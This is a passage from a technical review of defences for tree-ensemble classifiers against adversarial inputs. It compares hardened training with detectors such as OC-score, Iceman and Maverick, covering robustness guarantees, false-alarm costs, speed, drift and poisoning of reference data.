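The certificates described so far apply to individual inputs, usually from a test set. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies the whole input space instead. Its program, XCount, estimates how many regions are sensitive to changes in a chosen set of features.

The ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into cells, and the output is constant in each one. A cell is sensitive if crossing a limited number of thresholds on the chosen features can change the output by more than a set amount. In the paper's example, two features with two thresholds each give nine cells. Crossing one threshold on the first feature changes the output by more than 80 between only one pair of cells, whose outputs are −15 and 70. If the set amount is 80, those two cells are the only sensitive ones.

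Counting sensitive cells is harder than finding one. XCount divides the problem according to the values of the chosen features, then uses random sampling to avoid counting any cell twice. In the tests, each estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, while the next best program solved 721. It finished fewer than half when the ensemble had more than 400 thresholds.

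A defender could use the count to compare models. On census data, stronger regularisation (a training penalty that favours simpler trees) reduced the number of sensitive cells with almost no effect on accuracy. But a low count doesn't guarantee high adversarial accuracy at a given budget, because the count weights all cells equally, although they differ in size and many contain no real inputs. It also limits the number of thresholds crossed rather than the size of the change.

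### An attacker who knows about the detector

The attacks in the OC-score study only had to fool the ensemble. An attacker who knows about OC-score must also keep the score low enough to avoid being flagged. Both the label and the score depend only on which leaves the input reaches, so inputs that reach the same leaves form a box with one label and one score. The attacker needs only one box within the budget that has the wrong label and a low score.

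The extra condition can't give the attacker more options, and it may remove many, but how many is unknown. The number can't be derived from the OC-score theorem, because the theorem assumes that attacks use unusual output configurations. Keeping the reference set secret would make the score harder to calculate, but an attacker with similar data might be able to estimate it.

An adequate test would first set the detector's threshold so that it flags an acceptable share of clean inputs, perhaps 1%. It would then search, for each test input, for any change within the budget that makes the ensemble give a wrong label without the detector flagging the input. The result would be the share of inputs for which such a change exists, compared with the share for the ensemble without a detector. An exact search on a small ensemble could prove that some inputs have no such change, but a search that found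 nothing on a large ensemble would be weaker evidence.

No one appears to have tested OC-score, Iceman, Maverick or any other detector for tree ensembles against an attacker who knows the detector and published the results. The closest published test is in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), where the detector is a random forest but the model it protects is a neural network. An attacker who knew which features the detector used turned 16.5% of 1,700 detected adversarial examples into undetected ones that still fooled the network, compared with 25.7% for a competing detector. According to the paper, the network and the detector are hard to attack together because the random forest has no gradient. The lack of a gradient would give OC-score little protection, since attacks designed for tree ensembles already work without gradients.

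Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors for neural networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found that many failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence was in use. Properties that researchers had believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples turned out not to be. OC-score may have the same weakness, because it relies on the supposed property that adversarial examples have unusual output configurations, and the attacks tested so far were not designed to avoid such configurations.

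An adaptive test can also be too weak. Tramèr gives the example of a detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), which reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on handwritten digits. The attacker's budget was much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore have replaced many of the images with real images from another class, which no detector could be expected to flag.

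### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr's theorem, introduced in the last section, shows that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and has at least as high a clean accuracy. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a benign input and a malicious one lie 0.15 apart. With a budget of 0.075, an attacker can move either input to the midpoint, so no classifier can be robust on both. A detector can reject the midpoint and still accept both originals. But with a budget of 0.15, the attacker can turn the malicious input into the benign one, which the detector must accept.

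Tramèr checked several detectors, including one for photographs that reportedly had 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier managed only 30%. Either the detector was an unrecognised breakthrough in classification or its tests missed stronger attacks. Tramèr considers missed attacks a major reason for such results, because most of the 14 detection studies didn't test adaptive attackers.

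The same check could apply to tree ensembles if researchers reported error rates at a stated budget. The robust risk is at most the sum of the share of clean inputs mislabelled, the share of clean inputs flagged and the share of attacks missed. If these were 2%, 3% and 5% for images of sandals and sneakers at a budget of 0.8, they would imply a classifier with 90% adversarial accuracy at 0.4. The best hardened ensemble in the GROOT tests had 75.9%, so such a claim would need very strong evidence.

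The claim could still be true, because the implied classifier might be far too slow to use. Tramèr's scepticism rests on evidence that robust image classifiers are limited by their training data rather than by computing power. Adversarial training can achieve 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones. This evidence is not a proof, and the same limit may not hold for tree ensembles.

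The theorem also requires a distance that is the same in both directions, which GROOT's asymmetric threat models don't have. If a fraudster can lower a feature but not raise it, the implied classifier may search among inputs the fraudster could never produce, and the detector gives no guarantee for those inputs.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves an input by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with the wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of the altered input must then have that wrong label, including the midpoint between it and the original. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier is not robust at ε/2, which contradicts the assumption.

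For a tree ensemble, a verifier can run this check on each incoming input. Calzavara and colleagues measured 96% adversarial accuracy for a large-spread boosted ensemble on webspam at a budget of 0.0008. With their verifier as a detector, the ensemble would fail on only about 4% of the test inputs at twice that budget, even against an adaptive attacker. Judging by their timings, each check would take about 8 milliseconds. The system would also reject clean inputs near a decision boundary, so it would correctly label about 96% of clean inputs instead of 99%. This guarantee follows from Tramèr's proof, but the verifier has not been tested as a detector. A reactive defence can therefore have a guarantee, although OC-score currently has none.

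Detectors can still be useful under Tramèr's result, since resisting changes twice as large is a real advantage. Proven results for neural networks fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at twice that distance, 8/255.

### Larger changes and new attacks

A certificate for a budget of 0.1 gives no guarantee against a change of 0.11. OC-score has no fixed budget and may flag larger changes more easily, because they tend to change more of the leaves an example reaches. But an attacker who can change an example enough to copy a training example from the wrong class can get a score of 0. A detector's wider coverage is therefore most useful against attackers who aren't trying to evade it.

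An attack can also be new rather than an altered version of a known one. Zaro tested both cases with undefended ensembles that detect attacks in network traffic. With a budget of 0.2, the exact search showed that the random forest and XGBoost would still detect over 99% of altered attack records. Zaro then retrained the models six times, each time leaving out one family of attacks, and tested them on the missing family. The models' thresholds let them flag about 1% of benign traffic.

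| Family missing from training | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% |
| Port scanning | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% |

Both models detected distributed denial-of-service attacks, probably because these resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks still in the training data. They detected the other families less reliably. The random forest found over 80% of port scans in two runs but only about a quarter in the other three. The botnet and web-attack figures are rough because each run had only 221 botnet and 32 web-attack test records.

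XGBoost's results on port scans also show how ROC AUC can mislead. Its ROC AUC for distinguishing unseen port scans from benign traffic was 0.949, but it detected only about 10% of the scans at the threshold in use. It ranked the scans above most benign traffic, but not above the most unusual 1% of that traffic. OC-score's ROC AUC of 0.90 to 1.00 could also hide poor detection when few false alarms are acceptable.

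Looking for unusual traffic didn't solve the problem. An isolation forest trained only on benign traffic detected an average of 10.5% of the missing families, and an autoencoder detected 4.6%. OC-score might do better if new attacks labelled benign reach unusual combinations of leaves, but Zaro didn't test it.

The high robustness figures depend on the threat model, which let the attacker change only about half of the features. The altered records were rows of numbers, not real network traffic, and most were inconsistent: the number of bytes per second, for example, might not match the total bytes and the duration. Zaro repeated most of the attacks with these values corrected and found almost no difference for the tree ensembles. However, even a consistent record may not correspond to traffic that an attacker could send.

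The results also depend on the data. On a second dataset, from 2018, the models still detected at least 99% of altered attacks, but they detected more of the missing families, averaging 83.3% for the random forest and 71.0% for XGBoost. The gap between robustness and detection of new attacks remained, but for XGBoost it was about half as large.

In another 2026 study, Rajhans and Khawarev call undefended XGBoost "highly susceptible" to random searches such as Square Attack because of its step-like output. Zaro's XGBoost model has the same structure yet resisted an exact search, so structure alone can't explain the weakness. The two studies used different data, scaled the features differently and measured different things, so neither result shows how robust an undefended ensemble would be in another system.

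## Costs in use: errors, false alarms, speed and upkeep

Robust training can make a model misclassify more inputs in daily use, even without attacks, and the operator must retrain the model for each new threat model. A detector adds false alarms, each of which a person or another system must handle.

### When attacks are rare

A hypothetical system receives one million inputs a day, of which 0.1% are adversarial. Its detector catches 97% of the adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 3% of the others. This produces 970 correct flags and 29,970 false ones a day, so only about 3% of flags are correct.

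A hardened model whose clean accuracy is one percentage point lower would make about 10,000 extra errors a day. That is a third of the number of false flags, but these errors are unmarked, so nobody knows which labels to check.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

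Here p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, TPR is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of non-adversarial inputs that it flags. If half of the inputs are adversarial, the detector in the illustration has a precision of 97%. The main tests of OC-score, Iceman and Maverick all used sets with this even split.

In 2022, Devos and colleagues reduced the adversarial share from a half to one in eleven and found that OC-score's ROC AUC stayed about the same. This is expected, because ROC AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows, for a different kind of detector, that precision can vary more than tenfold while ROC AUC stays fixed.

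Maverick falsely flagged only about 0.1% of normal messages in the Genesis data. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani calculate that a fast vehicle network can carry 8,929 messages a second, so a fully loaded one would still produce about nine false flags every second.

### What each error costs

The cheaper defence depends on the attack rate and on the cost of each kind of error. To continue the illustration, suppose that hardening stops 70% of the attacks that would fool the ordinary model. Suppose also that a reviewer always finds the right label, and that an extra error on a clean input costs as much as one review. If a successful attack costs as much as A reviews, the daily costs are:

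- no defence: 1,000·A
- hardened model: 9,990 + 300·A
- detector: 30,940 + 30·A

Having no defence is cheapest if A is below about 14, the hardened model is cheapest if A is between about 14 and 78, and the detector is cheapest above that. The next table gives the results for other attack rates.

| Adversarial share | Flags that are right | Hardening beats no defence if A is above | Detector beats hardening if A is above |
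|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 0.13 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 25% | 1.4 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 14 | 78 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 143 | 744 |

When attacks are very rare, reviewing about 30,000 false flags a day is justified only if each attack is very costly. The cost of misclassifying clean inputs also matters. If 0.1% of inputs are adversarial and each such error costs more than about three reviews, the detector is cheaper than hardening, regardless of how much an attack costs.

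The result also depends heavily on the detector's threshold. If a higher threshold reduced false flags to 0.3% of ordinary inputs and the detector still caught 80% of attacks, its daily cost would be 3,797 + 200·A, which is below the cost of hardening for any A. The published ROC AUCs for OC-score don't show whether it can achieve both rates together on a given dataset.

### How many alerts people can handle

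Montaruli and colleagues measured the same trade-off on real uploads to PyPI. Their detector was a hardened XGBoost model whose positive class is "malicious", not "adversarial". Over 37 days it checked 91,949 releases, of which 216 (0.23%) were malicious. The last column assumes each alert takes one minute to check.

| False-positive rate | Malicious releases found | False alarms | Alerts that were right | Time spent on false alarms |
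|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% | 29 hours a week |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% | 2.5 hours a week |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% | 15 minutes a week |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% | 7 minutes a week |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to review malware alerts. They started a malware scanner in 2020 but dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. A false-positive rate of 0.1% seems to fit within their available time, but at that setting the detector misses more than half of the malicious releases. Checking the 92 true alerts would also take about 17 minutes a week, which Montaruli and colleagues leave out of their estimate.

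A company with fewer packages to check than PyPI can accept a much higher false-positive rate. The researchers ran the same detector, set to the threshold that gave a 10% false-positive rate on PyPI, on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used. It raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or just over one a day. None of the company's packages was attacked in that time, so the trial couldn't show how well the detector catches attacks.

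Those 46 alarms are 2.9% of the company's releases, not 10%, presumably because established packages look less suspicious than the average new upload. The mix of legitimate inputs can change the number of false alarms even if the threshold stays the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in another field. One detector with a ROC AUC of 0.879 wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary cases but 38.7% of harmless cases that were hard to tell from attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

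According to a review of intrusion-detection studies in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), no single false-positive rate suits every system, and a rate from a benchmark may not hold in use.

An operator can reduce the load by checking only the most important decisions. Suppose 5% of the million daily inputs are high-value payments, and these include half of the attacks. Running the detector only on these payments would give 485 true flags and 1,485 false ones, so about a quarter of the flags would be right. The other 500 attacks would go unchecked, but would do less damage if the payments were small. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends this approach. It gives the example of calling a customer back before a large transfer, where more false alarms may be acceptable than in blocking routine calls.

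Some systems have to act before anyone can review an input. A driver can't wait for an analyst to approve a braking message. Maverick therefore attaches its score to a security report, which the car can filter and forward to the manufacturer's security centre. This helps the manufacturer respond, but the car still needs a rule for whether to obey the suspicious message in the meantime. If the car ignores such messages, a false alarm could block a genuine command.

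### The price of robustness on clean inputs

Assuming that robust training lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point may greatly overstate or understate the loss. In the 2022 tests by Devos and colleagues, GROOT forests were 2 to 20 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost. On webspam, the accuracies were 80% and 99%, which would mean 190,000 extra errors per million inputs, over six times the number of false flags in the illustration. The researchers weren't trying to train the most accurate models, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. Gerlach and colleagues, who did tune their models, found GROOT forests about as accurate as ordinary forests on the fraud and ionosphere data.

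*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) studied the trade-off on real card payments. The data included about 34 million online payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The simulated fraudster could change the amount, time or location of a payment, or switch to another stolen card. The program then recalculated the features affected by these changes, such as the number of payments on the card in the last 24 hours.

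Performance was measured only at false-positive rates up to 1%, with "fraudulent" as the positive class, because fraud teams have to limit the number of alerts. Even without attacks, the ordinary model caught 58% of fraud at a 1% false-positive rate, which implies that about 41% of its alerts were correct.

Training on attacks lowered performance on clean data by 4% to 7%. Without it, performance fell by about 30% under moderate attacks and to the level of guessing under the most aggressive ones. If training on attacks prevents the whole 30% loss, the gain outweighs the loss on clean data once roughly 12% to 19% of fraud attempts are adapted to the model. This estimate assumes that a 1% loss in performance matters equally with or without an attack. The break-even point would be lower against stronger attacks.

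The amount of altered data used in training also affects the detection rate. When Montaruli and colleagues added 20% of their altered packages to the training data, the detector found 69% of malicious packages in an 80-day collection of uploads, at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they added all of the altered packages, it found only 41%. A defender who retrains on attacks therefore needs to test the retrained detector on recent, unaltered data.

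### Speed at prediction time

A GROOT forest needs no extra step at prediction time, because hardening changes only the trees. OC-score's running time grows with the number of trees and the size of the reference set. Devos and colleagues' program gives each leaf an 8-bit number, so the processor can compare 32 stored configurations at once. In their 2023 tests, the program took less than 0.2 milliseconds per input on six of eight datasets.

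In the Maverick study, OC-score took an average of 6.3 milliseconds per message on the Ford data and 31.5 on the Genesis data, while Maverick took about 0.07 and 0.06. Fast vehicle networks allow only 0.112 milliseconds per message, which is the average message length of 112 bits divided by the network's top speed of one million bits a second. The newer type of network in the Genesis is five times as fast but carries messages five times as long, so the limit is the same. Older low-speed networks allow 0.896 milliseconds, which is still less than OC-score's average on either dataset.

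Several differences probably contribute to the gap between the two studies:

- The vehicle ensembles had 254 trees, compared with 50 to 100 in the 2023 tests, so each comparison took roughly 2.5 to 5 times as much work.
- Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute the delay to the search through the reference set. Most messages in their data were benign, so a message labelled benign had to be compared with nearly all the stored configurations.
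- Trees with more than 256 leaves need 16-bit leaf numbers, which make the program about half as fast. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used this version, with the full reference set, in their 2024 tests of Iceman. They may have done the same for Maverick.
- The computers differed. Devos and colleagues used an Intel E3-1225 processor with 32 GB of memory, and Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used an Intel i7-10875H, a laptop processor, with 16 GB. The laptop processor is the newer of the two, so hardware alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

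A smaller reference set can make OC-score much faster. On covtype, using a random 10% of the reference set cut the time by 97% and barely affected detection. The time fell more than proportionally, probably because the smaller set fits in the processor's cache, a small store of very fast memory. With 80 trees and one byte per leaf, the full set of about 417,000 configurations takes 33 MB, and a tenth of it takes 3.3 MB. On ijcnn1, the time fell roughly in proportion to the size of the set.

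Even with a 97% cut in running time, OC-score would take about 0.19 milliseconds on the Ford data and 0.95 milliseconds on the Genesis data, still over the limit for fast networks. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani don't report trying a smaller set of stored examples. A much smaller set might be fast enough, but it would probably cause more false alarms on rare kinds of normal message.

For many other uses, this difference in speed hardly matters. OC-score would process a million inputs in 200 seconds at 0.2 milliseconds each, or in just under nine hours at 31.5 milliseconds each. One computer could handle a million inputs a day at either speed, unless they arrive in bursts and each customer is waiting for an immediate answer.

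Iceman was 5 to 115 times faster than OC-score across its four datasets, because it doesn't search a reference set. Some older detectors also slow down on large datasets. In 2022, local outlier factor took 7.2 milliseconds per input on covtype when it used all the training data. With the smaller training sets used in 2023, it took less than 0.14 milliseconds on the larger datasets.

### Preparation before deployment

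The faster detectors do more of their work in advance. Iceman took 33 to 155 minutes to search for counterexample regions, and Maverick took 21 to 199 minutes to train its autoencoders. Building OC-score's reference set took less than five seconds on every dataset in the 2022 tests.

Iceman's search ran without parallel processing and Maverick's training ran without a graphics processor, so both could probably be faster. Maverick's large autoencoder uses a fair amount of memory, which may be a problem in a car. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest replacing it with several smaller ones.

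These preparation times matter little for a model that is deployed once and kept for a year, but they matter more for one that is retrained every day, because all three detectors depend on the exact trees. After retraining, leaf 4 in a tree may cover entirely different inputs, so the old reference set is useless. The operator then has to rebuild it, repeat Iceman's search or retrain Maverick's autoencoders before the new model has a working detector.

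### Keeping up with change

Ordinary inputs also change over time (data drift), for example when customers start buying new products or a software update changes the timing of network traffic. The ensemble may still label these inputs correctly, but they can reach combinations of leaves that were rare in training, so OC-score would flag more of them.

If the ensemble is still accurate, the operator can add recent examples to OC-score's reference set without retraining anything. Maverick's autoencoder needs retraining when normal behaviour changes. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest using Transcend, a method for detecting drift in malware classifiers, to decide when to retrain it.

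When the ensemble becomes outdated, neither a detector nor earlier robust training can replace new data. Montaruli and colleagues first trained their models on a dataset from 2023, then added packages from late 2024 and tested the models on the 216 malicious releases from spring 2025. The figures below are for a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Training | Found by ordinary XGBoost | Found by hardened XGBoost |
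|---|---|---|
| 2023 data only | 147 | 153 |
| 2023 data and late 2024 uploads | 167 | 180 |

Adding newer data helped more than hardening did, and doing both helped most. Still, Melo and colleagues argue for robust training in fraud detection because a robust model may need retraining less often. Fraudsters keep changing their methods, and frequent retraining is expensive. Their tests simulated such changes, and they suggest testing the idea on data from before and after a real change.

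A detector's threshold needs upkeep too. The operator can track the share of inputs flagged each day and check a sample of the flagged inputs. A sudden rise in that share might come from drift or an attack, so raising the threshold automatically would be risky. An attacker could send many unusual but harmless inputs, wait for the threshold to rise and then send the real attack.

A threshold chosen on a test set that is half attacks also tends to be too low for a system where attacks are rare. On such a test set, catching another 1% of attacks offsets wrongly flagging another 1% of normal inputs. In the illustration with a million inputs a day, the same change would catch 10 more attacks and add 9,990 false flags. Measuring a low false-positive rate also takes many normal inputs. The OC-score test sets had 2,000 each, so a rate of 0.1% would mean only two false flags.

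### Poisoned reference data

An attacker may also try to poison the data that defines normal behaviour. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani warn of this for Maverick and recommend keeping records that prove where the reference data came from. OC-score may be even easier to poison, because it uses only the nearest stored configuration. If a single adversarial example were stored under the wrong label, any later attack that reached the same leaves would score 0. Attacks that reached different leaves in some trees would also get through if the number of those trees was within the threshold.

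The operator shouldn't add inputs to the reference set only because the detector accepted them, since accepted inputs include the attacks it missed. Someone has to confirm the inputs' labels independently, which adds to the work of keeping up with drift. Using only a random 10% of the reference set would probably exclude a single poisoned example, but wouldn't help much if the attacker had inserted hundreds.

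Retraining a hardened ensemble on unverified inputs carries a similar risk. Poisoned examples can directly change the labels the model assigns, whereas a poisoned reference set affects only the detector.

### Models the operator can't change

A hospital or bank may be unable to use robust training because it can't replace its model, which a supplier owns or a regulator has approved in its current form. OC-score can still work if the operator can see which leaf each input reaches and has correctly labelled examples to build the reference set. Iceman needs the full trees so that VoTE can search them. If the supplier provides only labels or probabilities, neither method will work, and the operator can only use simpler checks, such as looking for unusual features or low confidence.

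A detector may also need separate approval. It doesn't alter the model's labels, but it changes how the system behaves by withholding some of them. The operator could first run the detector without letting it affect decisions, to measure its false alarms before seeking approval.

### Choosing a defence

Hardening suits a system that has to label every input immediately and has nobody to review doubtful cases. It works best when the operator can describe the attacker's abilities in advance and expects them to stay much the same. The operator should first use recent data to measure how much hardening reduces clean accuracy, because the loss ranged from almost nothing to 20 points in the tests.

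A detector is better than hardening when the model can't change or when hardening would reduce accuracy too much. The operator needs either a low volume of inputs or a very low false-positive rate, and a workable way to respond to each flag. OC-score suits operators who retrain often and can spare a few milliseconds per input. Maverick suits fast networks with stable models. Iceman is also fast, but the operator must know roughly how much attackers can change an input.

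Using both a hardened model and a detector makes most sense when successful attacks do serious damage and hardening only slightly reduces accuracy on clean inputs. The hardened model can then label every input, while the detector checks only the most valuable decisions.

Sometimes neither defence is worth its drawbacks. Zaro's ordinary ensembles, for example, were already very hard to evade. An operator who gets similar results under a realistic threat model would probably gain more from collecting new kinds of attack and retraining on them.
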